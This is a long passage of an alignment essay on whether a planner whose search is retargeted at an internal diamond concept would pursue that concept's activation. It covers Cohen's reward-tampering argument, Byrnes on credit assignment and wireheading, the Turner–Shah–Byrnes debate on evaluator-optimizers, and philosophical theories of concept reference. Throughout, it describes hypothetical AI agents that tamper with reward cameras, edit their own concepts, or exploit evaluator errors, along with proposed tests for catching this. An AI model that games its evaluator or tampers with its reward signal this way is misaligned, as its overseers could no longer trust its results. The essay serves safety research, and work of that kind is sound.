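Cohen doesn't think the assumptions hold for every agent, and he has designed an agent that violates assumption 2. Assumption 4 fails for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, because an experiment would use up too much of that time. Assumption 3 fails for a chess program, since "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on a planet simulating chess games and evaluating the results. But an agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras has already learned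 most of what the proximal model contains, so it can represent that model with little added complexity.

One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent has to receive this message somehow, for instance when someone presses a button. The proximal model can then become "the reward equals what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data. This makes the model a little more complicated, and enough such changes might lead the agent to disregard it. Cohen said he would like to see people work out whether that could succeed.

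The interviewers also raised an objection from the researcher Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training uses reward to select some agents over others, and the agents it selects need not want reward or even know about it. Cohen answered that an agent that learns new tasks as they come up must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, as a player does with the score of an unfamiliar game. The agent can interfere with those observations, whether or not anyone calls them reward. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to get reward. He sees no difference between saying that the chess program believes reward comes from winning and saying that it just wants to win. Either way, the program needs a very strong built-in bias towards the distal model.

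### Whether the argument applies to a goal set by hand

Cohen's agent runs the experiment with the piece of paper because it doesn't yet know what it should maximise, and the result changes what it pursues. A retargeted planner has no such uncertainty, because the engineers have already connected its search to a concept. If it hangs a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and its concept fires, it learns that the concept can misfire. This changes only the planner's beliefs, because its search doesn't treat the result as evidence about what the goal is.

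The argument also applies if engineers use the concept's activation as a reward. They might do this to improve the planner after retargeting it, or to train its estimate of how well things will go after the point where its search stops. The vault then corresponds to the magic box, the concept to the camera, and a glass stone to the piece of paper. If the concept has never misfired, every past reward fits both "I get reward for diamonds" and "I get reward when my diamond concept fires". A planner with a detailed model of its own workings could easily represent the second hypothesis, so assumption 3 would probably hold. Engineers who train a retargeted planner this way could lose the advantage of having set its goal by hand.

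Even without further training, the engineers have a problem much like the agent's, because they may not be able to tell from their data whether the direction they found represents diamonds or something about the system.

### Diamonds and the belief in diamonds

A critic of retargeting can argue that the direction tracks diamonds only through the system's beliefs about them. Activation along it is high if the system wrongly believes the vault is full, and low if the vault is full but the system doesn't know it. The engineers connect the planner to this activation and not to the vault, so if they tell it to maximize the activation, a false belief will serve as well as a true one. This is probably the best argument for expecting a retargeted planner to pursue its own activation.

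The argument is weak because every estimate depends on the beliefs of whoever makes it. A forecaster changes her estimate of tomorrow's rain only when her beliefs change, but she is still estimating rain, not what she will believe tomorrow. The same can be true of the planner. When it considers a plan, its world model assigns a value to the diamond variable in an imagined future vault. The planner can compare two imagined vaults by that value without considering its own future beliefs.

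A system that models itself may also have a variable for what it will believe. To predict whether it will stop and dig at a certain place, for example, it has to predict whether its diamond concept will fire there. Such a system could have one variable for "there are diamonds in the vault" and another for "my diamond concept is firing", and engineers could connect either of them to the search. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends distinguishing the syntactic properties of a goal representation from its semantic ones, a distinction it takes from linguistics and logic. Here the two variables could have the same syntax, because the search handles them in the same way, and still differ in what they are about. (What makes a variable be about one thing and not another is a question for philosophical theories of content.)

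Engineers could try to tell the variables apart by getting the system to imagine different futures and reading off the values. The results should look like this:

| Future the system imagines | Variable for diamonds | Variable for the concept firing |
|---|---|---|
| The vault is full and the system is looking at the diamonds | High | High |
| The vault is full and the system is permanently switched off | High | Low |
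| The vault is empty and an engineer has switched the concept on by hand | Low | High |
| The vault is empty and the system is looking at the bare floor | Low | Low |

Ordinary pictures of diamonds and of other things cover only the first and last rows, where the two variables agree. The future in which the system is switched off is especially useful, because a planner that pursues diamonds should still value a full vault it will never see, while one that pursues the firing of its concept should not.

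The test can also find a direction that represents neither. All four futures involve the diamond vault, so a direction that responds only to the topic of diamonds could be high in every row. A planner aimed at that direction might prefer futures with a lot of talk about diamonds. Engineers would also have to test futures that have nothing to do with diamonds and futures that mention them only in passing.

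A system with no model of itself has no variable for its concept firing, so engineers can't select that variable by mistake. The system also can't plan to make the concept fire, because it can't predict when it will fire. It could still accidentally choose to edit itself if it has learned only that the concept's firing and diamonds occur together. The worry that a planner will knowingly pursue its own activation therefore applies mainly to systems that understand themselves fairly well.

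### Credit assignment and wireheading drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to think that systems trained by reward will usually come to want things in the world. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he considers reinforcement learning systems that learn a model of the world, learn to predict their rewards from it, and plan using those predictions. These systems can't run the reward function on imagined situations, so they have to learn about it from the rewards they actually get.

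Byrnes describes such a system as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon is a simple updating process. If the agent gives a situation 10 points of desire and the reward signal is −5, the process reduces the mismatch, for instance by lowering the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The process works without any understanding of the world or of what determines the reward, so it relies on rules of thumb like this one. Deciding which concepts get credit or blame for a reward is called credit assignment.

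On this account, the agent plans according to its desires, and it will want the reward signal only if its world model contains a concept of that signal and the concept receives credit. Byrnes mentions three considerations that affect whether the concept receives credit.

One argument against this view is about timing. If credit goes mainly to whatever came slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself should get little of it. A planner sees the diamonds before it gets the reward for them, so the diamonds should get most of the credit.

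Another factor is the order in which the system learns things, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". A child learns early that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, she may learn that certain neural signals in her brain predict the same rewards. But she already expects the rewards when she eats candy, so there is no surprise left to make her want the neural signals. Suppose each delivery of diamonds brings a reward of 1 and each update halves the remaining prediction error. After ten deliveries, the diamond concept predicts all but about a thousandth of the reward. If the system then discovers the wire that carries its reward signal, the idea of the wire can receive credit for only that last thousandth.

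Byrnes also thinks that credit assignment may favor simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas. In the diamond planner, "the signal in my reward circuit" would then be less likely to get credit, because it is an abstract idea. But "diamond" is also more abstract than "sparkle", so the planner might end up wanting sparkling things in the world rather than diamonds or its own activation.

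Byrnes and Cohen in effect disagree about whether the agent would try the experiment of covering the camera with the piece of paper. Cohen's agent doesn't know what it should maximise, so the result is valuable to it. Byrnes's agent judges the experiment by the desires it already has, and if it already wants the number on the box to be high, covering the camera won't help.

But Byrnes's agent is safe only while it has no experience of getting the reward in some other way. If a piece of paper with a high number on it happens to fall in front of the camera, the agent gets an unexpected reward and may assign credit for it to the paper, the camera or the reward signal. An agent that explores a lot or works for many years will have many chances to stumble on something like this. Cohen's point about new video games is also still a problem for Byrnes, because an agent that has to identify a new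 goal within a few rounds may need to reason explicitly about what its reward depends on.

Byrnes does expect some desire for reward to develop. He distinguishes two kinds:

- A weak wireheading drive is a desire for higher reward, other things being equal.
- A strong wireheading drive is a desire for higher reward and nothing else.

He thinks that almost everyone has a weak drive to feel good and almost nobody has a strong one, since people generally care about other things too. An agent will sometimes be thinking about the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives, so that concept will get some credit, but so will many others. *Agents over Cartesian world models* allows for this mixture in its classification of agents, which includes people who value both states of their environment and their own happiness.

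Even a weak drive toward the internal signal could determine which plan the planner chooses if the signal has no upper limit. Suppose the diamond planner's score for a plan is the number of real diamonds plus λ times its predicted later activation. With the figures from the comparison of three plans, mining scores 6 + 6λ and the self-edit scores 10λ, so the planner prefers the edit only if λ is greater than 1.5. But if the edit could raise the activation to 1,000, even a planner that gives a diamond 100 times the weight of a unit of activation (λ = 0.01) would choose the edit, which would score 10 while mining would score 6.06. Engineers could prevent this by capping the activation.

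As a more direct remedy, Byrnes suggests finding the reward signal itself in the system's world model and locking its desirability to "neutral". He doesn't say how to find it, beyond using transparency tools. For a retargeted planner, the equivalent would be to lock the desirability of the variable that represents its diamond concept firing. Neutral seems better than negative, since a planner that assigned negative desirability to that firing might avoid looking at diamonds.

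Byrnes also considers finding a desirable concept in the world model and setting its value very high by hand. He has in mind the concept of the demon continuing to edit the agent's desires without interference. Valuing this highly would keep the agent open to correction. The proposal is very close to retargeting and shares the problem of telling two closely related variables apart. If engineers meant to neutralise the firing variable but neutralised the diamond variable instead, the planner would be left with no interest in diamonds.

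Timing and the order of learning don't help the engineers avoid that mistake, because they explain why a system's own learning would attach value to diamonds. An engineer who chooses a direction because it correlates with diamonds bypasses that learning, and may choose a variable that the system would have given hardly any credit.

### Wiring that would make the activation the goal

Whether a retargeted planner pursues its activation depends on which number reaches its evaluator. To find out, the engineers can have the planner imagine the self-edit, which leaves the vault empty and the concept firing at 10. If the evaluator receives 0, the planner is not scoring the edit by the activation it would produce. If it receives 10, at least one of the following is probably true:

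- The evaluator uses the concept as it will be after the edit. The engineers can replace it with a frozen copy of the present concept and apply the copy to the imagined vault. If this was the only fault, the score will fall to 0.
- The evaluator reads the variable for the concept firing. Freezing the concept won't help, because the system correctly predicts that the edited concept will fire. The score will also be low for a full vault that the system will never see again.
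- The score includes a learned estimate of future success, and the engineers trained that estimate on recorded activations. They can remove the estimate from the calculation and see whether the score falls. They can also search the training records for high activations that occurred without diamonds.

The score may also be a sum of several variables, in which case the drive could be weak. The edit might then score between 0 and 10, and the engineers would have to find the activation's weight and check whether the activation has a cap.

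A goal-seeking planner would pass the self-edit test because it applies its present concept to its future inputs, which would still show an empty vault after the edit. The engineers would also need to test it on a plan that leaves the vault empty but puts a picture of diamonds over the camera. If the planner predicts that the vault will be empty and still gives the plan a high score, its evaluator is scoring the predicted image, and the planner will pursue the picture.

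All these tests require the world model to predict correctly what the edit or the picture would do, because a wrong prediction can produce a high score even if the engineers have connected the right variable.

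## The view that plans will fool the planner's own evaluation

A planner that refuses to edit its concept or hang a picture in front of its camera can still fill the vault with glass. The argument against self-edits shows only that the planner will judge every future by its present goal, and under the present-reading rule the glass stones rank higher than real diamonds by that goal.

In late 2022, Alex Turner published three posts about this problem. The first two argue that an AI that searches for plans its evaluator will rate highly will exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and that nobody will build an evaluator good enough to prevent this. In the third, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner argues that an agent can do without such an evaluator if it values diamonds rather than high ratings. Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah questioned whether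 this difference would protect the people who build the agent.

### How search finds the evaluator's mistakes

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the son value-child in the first case and evaluation-child in the second.

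At first, the two children behave alike. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he notices that his model of his mother scores plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on him. He starts to put less effort into his work and more into being near the teacher. Much later, he discovers that the model would return 10 million if he drew certain symbols on an unused blackboard and tilted his head at 63 degrees, compared with the 8 or 9 it returns for good behaviour.

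Evaluation-child's mother never has to see the blackboard, because he consults only his model of her. Turner stresses that this isn't tampering with a reward device. One remedy for tampering is to have the agent score imagined futures directly with its evaluator, but evaluation-child already does that, which is how he finds the symbols.

A planner can also run into such errors without studying its evaluator. When ratings contain errors, choosing the highest-rated plan tends to select plans that are overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The danger grows with the number of plans the planner compares. Suppose one possible plan in 10,000 produces something like the glass stones. A planner that compares five random plans has about a 0.05% chance of coming across one, while one that compares 100,000 is almost certain to.

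Turner thinks this is why people usually get by with unreliable judgement. If he is choosing between three research directions and is grumpy while he considers the second, he may pick the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him. A planner that searches every possible sequence of actions, however, has to evaluate even the most misleading plans. Some of these might describe a manipulative superintelligence in such detail that anyone who thought the plan through would be persuaded to choose it.

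One of Turner's examples is very close to retargeting. An AI has a humanlike concept of diamonds and rates each plan by how strongly its drive for diamonds fires when it imagines the outcome. If the AI searches all plans for the highest rating, Turner expects it to choose objects that activate the concept as strongly as possible, which need not be diamonds.

He gives two main reasons for thinking that no evaluator will be robust enough. The first is that simple goals seem no safer than complicated ones. He can't think of an evaluator for petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry that would be safe if a superintelligence searched a large space of real-world plans for the best score. This counts against the hope that choosing a crisp concept such as "diamond" would make retargeting safe.

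The second reason is a reply to people who say that checking a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner doubts this when the planner knows how the checker works and designs plans to exploit its weaknesses. He expects a human-level evaluator to fail against a human-level planner, and sees no reason for the evaluator's chances to improve as both become more capable. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He doesn't derive these figures from measurements.

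He allows exceptions. An evaluator that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else can't be fooled, but whoever wrote it must already have known the plan. There may also be little to exploit if the planner can choose only among a few simple actions. The problem arises when engineers want a plan they couldn't have specified themselves.

A planner still loses at most 2ε if its evaluator is never off by more than ε, as Wentworth's 2023 plan guarantees. Turner in effect claims that ε will be enormous for any evaluator that has to rate every plan a superintelligence could think of. For a planner that can reach only a small set of ordinary plans, ε might be small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

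### An agent that values diamonds

Turner's alternative starts from an account of human values. He calls values "shards", meaning influences on a person's decisions that past rewards have built up and that certain situations activate. A person who values candy might have thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when she sees it, planning how to get some when she is hungry, and salivating when she hears the word.

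If she lost the last of these, she would still value candy. Turner contrasts this with a search that maximises a function, where one badly misjudged plan can decide the outcome. He also thinks her brain contains no number that anyone could maximise to get a future full of candy. The plan that made her candy circuits fire hardest would probably be a strange input that fooled them, even though her love of candy is genuine.

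In his terms, an evaluator-optimizing agent (he writes "grader-optimizer") is trying to get a high output from its evaluator. A value-executing agent may also rate plans, but it uses the ratings as a tool for getting what it values. Turner argues that a value-executing agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid fooling itself:

1. The agent chooses between plans by how many diamonds it expects from them.
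2. Deciding what to think about next is also a choice, so the agent predicts where different lines of thought would lead.
3. It predicts that imagining manipulative superintelligences in detail would leave it with a bad plan and few diamonds, and that working on its methods of diamond synthesis would lead to more.
4. It works on synthesis.

Suppose an agent can foresee the results of two ways to spend a day. If it searches through strange plans, it will adopt one that it rates at 1,000 diamonds but that produces none. If it works on synthesis, it will find a plan that it rates at 60 and that produces 60. A value-executing agent compares the diamonds produced, 0 and 60, and works on synthesis, while an evaluator-optimizing agent compares the ratings, 1,000 and 60, and looks for the strange plan. People sometimes have this kind of foresight, as when someone knows that an evening with a skilled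 salesman will end in a purchase they regret, even though it will seem sensible at the time.

Turner accepts that value-executing agents can fool themselves. Value-child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible, and die as a result. One value can also distort an agent's judgment about whether a plan serves another, as when someone who wants a golden laptop tells himself that buying it will stimulate the economy and help people. But Turner argues that because such an agent isn't looking for these errors, they should be far rarer and milder than in an agent that is.

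The researcher Vivek Hebbar suggested another way to explain an agent that distrusts its own evaluator. The agent could be loyal to an ideal utility function U, which its evaluator only approximates. When applied to the plan "search widely for whatever I rate highest", the evaluator can predict that the result would probably do badly by U, and so give the plan a low rating. Turner doesn't think people work like this. He doesn't think a person's values approximate an ideal function. He thinks the values themselves guide the search for plans and give the person any reasons to improve that search.

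### The same mistake from the designer's side

Byrnes objected that Turner was comparing the two designs from different points of view. Suppose Byrnes wants diamonds as he understands them. If he builds a value-executing agent, it will pursue diamonds as the agent understands them, while an evaluator-optimizing agent will pursue them as its evaluator understands them. Either understanding may differ from his, and then the AI will find an edge case that he would never have accepted. The value-executing agent will see this edge case as a brilliant way to make lots of diamonds. There is no conflict inside that system, but only because the system doesn't include the programmer.

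He also doubted that values have a special tolerance for damage. An evaluator could contain a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and rate a plan by a weighted average of the grades of the patterns it resembles. It would probably work just as well without a few of those patterns. Byrnes thought that Turner's real complaint was about simple evaluators that never get updated and have a huge space of plans to rate.

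After they talked, Turner blamed much of the disagreement on his own unclear writing and added a clarification to the first post. He had meant to condemn only searches in which the evaluator's output is the main or only thing the planner optimises, not every search that uses an evaluator. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he isn't an evaluator-optimizer, but he would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

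The clarification deals with the complaint about evaluators in general, but not with the edge cases. A commenter asked what happens when the agent's diamond value and people's judgment differ on whether an outcome contains diamonds. Turner replied that the agent becomes more likely to choose the plan, just as it does when they agree. So a value-executing agent whose diamond value covers glass stones will make glass.

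This limits how much the four-step argument helps the diamond planner. The argument works best against plans that corrupt the evaluation while the agent is thinking about them. Before thinking such a plan through, the agent can predict that doing so would leave it manipulated and without diamonds, and it can use its concept to judge correctly that this future contains none. The glass plan doesn't corrupt anything. When the agent asks how many diamonds a search for such plans would lead to, it imagines a vault of glass stones, applies its usual concept and gets 9. To get a lower answer, it would need an estimate of the number of diamonds that doesn't depend on this misjudgment.

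### Shah's search for the asymmetry

Turner's third post includes a rough program for a value-executing agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five modifications using a generative model, which is trained to produce suggestions. The world model predicts the consequences, and the agent's diamond value scores them. The program is meant to adopt the first modification that improves the score and repeat until it finds no more improvements.

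Shah was surprised, because this program looked to him like an ordinary planner of the kind Turner was warning against. It seemed to suggest modifications only to get a higher score. He asked what Turner would have to change to turn it into an evaluator-optimizer.

Turner's answer was to replace the diamond value. In the original program, a value for diamonds steers the agent's plans. In the changed one, a value for the output of a diamond evaluator steers them instead. Shah wrote the two versions as questions to the world model:

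| Agent | Question it asks about a plan's consequences | Its answer for a plan to build a device that tricks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| With a diamond value | How many diamonds will there be? | Low, if the world model sees through the trick |
| With a value for the evaluator's output | What will the diamond evaluator return? | High, if the evaluator falls for the trick |

Shah argued that, described this way, both agents choose plans by the output of a predictive model and need that model to detect tricks. The first agent could do badly if its world model missed the deception, and the second could do well if its evaluator examined plans carefully and gave low scores to any that would deceive or replace it. He thought Turner needed to show that the evaluator would be much worse than the world model at detecting tricks.

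Turner replied that the agents would also think of different plans. He had at first told Shah that changing the value was enough, and he apologised for leaving out the part of the agent that suggests plans. An agent rewarded in training for high evaluator outputs would have learned to suggest things like studying the evaluator's code, while an agent rewarded for diamonds would mostly suggest ways to make diamonds. He compared them to a businessman and an animal-welfare activist, who think of different plans as well as rating the same plans differently.

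Shah accepted this but didn't see how it helped. If the difference comes from what training rewarded, then Turner has to explain how people would reward the right things, which he had skipped when comparing the finished agents. The mother might try to produce value-child and get "almost-value-child", who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Or people might reward an AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they thought the diamonds were real, and so train it to value the pictures. To instil the right value, people have to judge the AI's plans accurately during training, which is much the same skill a robust evaluator would need.

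A commenter defending Turner's view replied that people building an evaluator-optimizing agent have to make it care about the evaluator's output and also make the evaluator impossible to exploit, whereas a value-executing agent only has to care about diamonds and can then use its own intelligence to avoid mistakes. Shah accepted this but thought both difficulties came from a deeper problem, which is that people find it hard to judge an AI's plans. Shah thought either design could work if people solved that problem.

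He also doubted that reflection favours value-executing agents. In his example, an AI with a diamond value runs a fleet of diamond factories and discovers a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the stones. At its scale, even a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. Shah suggested that this looks a lot like a search for errors in its own concept, which the AI would have to make an effort to resist. The commenter replied that the AI's diamond value would guide that thinking too. The AI could look for savings that didn't raise the question or, before accepting the change, make sure that it wouldn't lower its standard of purity again.

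Shah granted that such an AI would try to protect its concept, but he expected a reflective evaluator-optimizer to do the same. Turner had described a man called Bill who only wants to believe that he has diamonds. Shah pointed out that Bill might study neuroscience and consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, to make sure that he would still be the one enjoying the belief. Bill isn't making an error by his own standards, only by those of someone who wanted diamonds from him.

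Shah is right that reflection by itself doesn't favour either agent, since each will use it to protect what it cares about. But if both discover an easy way to fool their evaluators, the agent that cares about diamonds has a reason to guard against it, while the agent that cares about the evaluator's output has a reason to use it. This difference matters in practice only if the first agent can tell diamonds from whatever fools the evaluator, an ability Turner mostly takes for granted in these posts.

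Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact line between the two kinds of agent and had relied on examples to convey it. He offered a few definitions but considered none of them sufficient. One was that an evaluator-optimizer plans around what its evaluator would return, while other agents just use the evaluator to rate plans higher or lower. After Shah objected that he had never said values or evaluators must be perfect, Turner replaced "perfect" with "robust" throughout the third post.

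He then suggested that he and Shah mainly disagreed about difficulty. He thought it was "very very hard" to build an evaluator-optimizer as intended and moderate to hard to build a value-executing agent, and guessed that Shah would call both hard. He thought getting good results from an agent once it had the intended structure was "extremely hard" for evaluator-optimizers and hard for value-executing agents, and guessed that Shah would say very hard and hard, respectively. Shah didn't think the exchange had resolved much, because he still couldn't say which proposed systems counted as evaluator-optimizers.

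### Which kind of agent a retargeted search would be

The plain version of retargeting seems to be the kind of design Turner objects to. Engineers connect a powerful search to a concept, and the system carries out whichever plan gets the highest reading. The search then optimises only the evaluator's output, which fits Turner's clarified description. In the third post, he also warns against scanning a brain for the part that represents a value and then optimising it as hard as possible. The search will pick the glass because it selects for the highest reading, even if nothing in the system wants a high reading.

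The bare instruction to retarget the search leaves room for other designs, though, and four features of the wiring would affect the result.

The most important factor is which signal the evaluator uses to score plans. If the world model keeps its own estimate of the number of diamonds and the engineers connect the search to that estimate, a plan that fills the vault with glass scores 0. If they instead connect the search to the diamond concept's response to the imagined vault, the system may still choose the glass even when its world model correctly represents the stones as glass, because that information doesn't affect the score.

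A search that engineers have just retargeted at the diamond concept still has the habits it learned while pursuing other goals. It was never rewarded for exploiting that concept, so by Turner's argument about training, it should produce fewer plans that exploit it than a trained evaluator-optimizer would. This advantage may not last. Wentworth hopes for a general-purpose search that can work out useful shortcuts for any goal. If such a search has information about how its diamond concept works, it could find on its first attempt at planning that sparkle raises the score. Continued training for higher scores would teach the system the same thing more slowly.

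A third feature is how long the search runs. Turner's program evaluates only five modifications per round, but a long search can still reach a bad plan. If one suggestion in 10,000 leads to glass and the suggestions are independent, a planner that runs for 1,000 rounds has about a 39% chance of encountering at least one. It would then swap a mining plan that scores 6 for a glass plan that scores 9. Making small improvements one at a time delays the problem, and whether the delay is long enough depends on how rare the bad plans are and when the engineers stop the search.

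Finally, designs differ in whether the search evaluates the consequences of its own thinking. Turner's agent avoids a dangerous line of thought by predicting its consequences beforehand, whereas an ordinary search explores whatever looks promising and rates it afterwards. Engineers could let the outermost search treat "look through a million unusual designs" as an action with consequences. This might keep the system away from plans that would manipulate it, but not from glass if the search still relied on the concept's response, because a vault of glass would look like a good consequence.

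A retargeted search would therefore be an evaluator-optimizer by default. It would come close to Turner's value-executing agent if it targeted the world model's own estimate of the number of diamonds and also used that estimate to choose which lines of thought to pursue. Byrnes's objection would still apply, since the estimate might not match what the engineers mean by a diamond.

Turner describes values as thousands of separate influences that reward has built up, and he doesn't say whether a single target that engineers set by hand could count as a value. He mentions in his program that a plan may involve running a different kind of search, but he gives no rule for predicting which searches would mislead the agent.

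One commenter argued that the difference between the two kinds of agent would fade as agents matured. He gave the example of a man who bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. The man's aversion to spiders doesn't stop him, because he never pictures any there. If he had made "avoid spiders" an explicit goal, he would have thought to check. The commenter expected capable agents to turn all their values into explicit goals and eventually combine them into one utility function. Errors in that function would then matter as much as ever. Another commenter replied that an agent's existing values would still decide which explicit goals it adopted, and doubted that minds contain a separate planner that could take over. Retargeting assumes that such a planner exists and gives it an explicit goal from the start.

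If the concept is the system's only way to tell diamonds from glass, it will make no difference what the evaluator reads, because the world model's estimate for the glass plan will also be 9.

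## What makes an internal concept refer to something

The glass stones fool the planner only if its concept refers to diamonds. The concept's activation rises for diamonds, for good imitations, and perhaps for a crossword clue about the hardest gemstone. If the concept refers to sparkling stones, the planner that makes glass has achieved its goal. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s about what makes an internal state refer to one of the things that activate it and not the others, and their theories imply different answers about whether the glass fools the planner.

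### Origins, information and inference

One answer is that a concept refers to whatever kind of thing it came from. The philosopher Hilary Putnam supported this with a thought experiment. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ instead of H2O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam argued that people on Earth were still talking about H2O and their twins about XYZ, because each group had learned its word from a different substance. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people who said "water" left its reference to be settled by a hidden nature behind the properties they recognised it by. Saul Kripke gave a related account of names, in which somebody attaches a name to a thing and later speakers who pick up the name refer to that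 thing, even if most of what they believe about it is false.

If a system learned its diamond concept from a tray of real diamonds, then on this account the concept refers to crystalline carbon, and a glass stone is not a diamond however strongly it activates the concept. If a third of the stones on the tray were glass, the concept might refer to both materials, much as "jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite, which people once took for a single mineral because no chemical test could separate them. Reference is harder to settle if the system learned from photographs, because the camera's pixels are then as much a part of the concept's history as the stones.

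Fred Dretske started from the fact that one thing can carry information about another, as tree rings do about a tree's age. On his definition, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and the probability of C given R is 1, assuming certain background conditions. This rules out false indication. If one in 10,000 activations of a diamond concept comes from a glass stone, the probability of a diamond given the activation is only 0.9999, so the concept doesn't indicate diamonds. At best it indicates something broader, such as "a diamond or a glass stone".

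On another account, a concept is about diamonds because of its role in reasoning, which consists of its connections to other concepts. The system infers, for example, that a diamond is carbon, that a steel file won't mark it, and that a jeweller will pay for it. A system that knows the stones came out of a glass furnace will infer that they aren't carbon, so applying its diamond concept to them is a mistake by the standard of its own inferences. But if the system doesn't know about the furnace, it reasons about the vault in the same way whether the vault holds diamonds or perfect imitations, just as people on both planets reasoned about water in the same way in 1750. The concept's role also changes a little whenever the system learns something about diamonds, and it is hard to say which of these changes preserve its meaning.

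### The disjunction problem

The general difficulty is usually called the disjunction problem, the name Jerry Fodor gave it in 1984. People sometimes mistake a fox for a dog in bad light, and a theory of meaning ought to count that as an error. But if a thought means whatever causes it, a "dog" thought means "dog, or fox in bad light", because foxes in bad light are among the causes of such thoughts. The disjunction (the "or") makes the thought true of the fox, and every apparent error becomes a correct use of a broader concept.

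For the diamond planner, the concept would mean "diamond or convincing glass stone". A planner that filled the vault with glass would have found an easy way to achieve its goal, and would not have deceived itself. Only the engineers would have made a mistake, by taking the direction for a concept of diamonds.

Most replies try to separate the causes that determine a concept's meaning from those that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* finds no reply that philosophers generally accept, and notes a recurring suspicion that the replies tacitly rely on the notion of meaning they are supposed to explain.

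Dennis Stampe replied that only causes operating under normal conditions count. In good light and under a jeweller's loupe, a glass stone might no longer trigger the concept, so the concept would not refer to glass. But it could then mean "diamond seen through a loupe". Even in good conditions, whenever the system sees a diamond, an image of the diamond also falls on its sensor, and the concept might mean that image. Philosophers call this the distality problem. A planner that hangs a picture of diamonds in front of its camera has made an error only if its concept refers to the stone rather than the image. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, argue that a theory has to solve both problems, and they call the combined challenge "the hard problem". They examine 8 basic theories that explain meaning purely by probabilities and causes, along with 240 hybrids.

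In 1981, Dretske proposed that the learning period fixes a concept's content. While a pupil is learning the concept "dog", a teacher makes sure that it responds to real dogs, and if something else triggers it later, that is an error. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends. He added that a fox shown to the pupil just before the end of learning would also have triggered the concept, so the pupil might as well have learned "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant "dog" explains the meaning in one mind by the meaning in another.

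The objection about timing is weaker for a neural network, because engineers can freeze its weights at a definite step. The fox objection is harder to dismiss. A network that never saw glass in training would have fired at a glass stone on the last day of training as readily as it does now. A defender of the theory can reply that if the training data had contained correctly labelled glass stones, training would have pushed the activation down. That is a fact about the training procedure and doesn't depend on what anyone meant. But this only works if the labels would have been correct. If the labellers worked from photographs, they would probably have called the glass "diamond" too.

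Fodor's own reply, the asymmetric dependency theory, is that a concept means the cause on which its other causes depend. Foxes set off the "dog" concept only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop as well, but a person could learn to tell foxes from dogs and still recognise dogs. In the vault example, glass sets off the diamond concept only because diamonds do, so on this theory applying the concept to glass is an error.

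Two objections to Fodor's theory are especially awkward for retargeting. First, electrodes in a brain could produce the "dog" state directly, even if dogs never had. Engineers who raise a concept's activation by hand, or a planner that edits its own concept, do the same. Fodor requires every other cause of a diamond concept to depend on diamonds, so his theory assigns no meaning to one that engineers can switch on directly. Second, a concept may respond to things it can't tell apart. If the diamond concept responds only to sparkle, engineers can't stop it responding to good glass without also stopping it responding to diamonds. The dependence then runs both ways, as it did for jadeite and nephrite, so the concept refers to neither diamonds nor glass.

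On Robert Rupert's best test theory, which covers only natural kinds, a concept refers to the kind that sets it off in the highest proportion of encounters. If one kind has set off a concept in 4 of 6 encounters and another in 3 of 3, the concept refers to the second, although the first set it off more often in total. A dog concept therefore still refers to dogs if foxes set it off only on dark nights. But the theory works badly for a planner that makes the things it encounters. Suppose a planner's diamond concept has fired at 950 of the first 1,000 diamonds. The planner then manufactures glass stones designed to set off the concept, and all of the first 1,000 do. If this glass counts as a natural kind, which a defender of the theory could well deny, the concept now refers to glass, and the planner is no longer mistaken when it applies the concept to glass.

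### What training shaped the concept to do

A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it to measure either. Which one a given instrument measures depends on what it is for. Some philosophers similarly hold that a concept is about whatever it has the function of responding to or corresponding with. A concept can misrepresent, on this account, because things sometimes fail to perform their functions. These philosophers usually take a concept's function to be whatever natural selection or learning selected it for, and in an artificial system, training would do the selecting.

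It can be hard to tell what an internal state's function is, as Dretske showed with bacteria that live in the sea and die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to the oxygen-free mud. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a state refers to a definite distant object only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that object. By this standard, a planner's diamond concept is a better candidate for referring to diamonds if the planner can learn to apply it using a scratch test, a shipping record or an X-ray pattern than if the concept has only ever responded to sparkle. Philosophers dispute whether this solves the problem.

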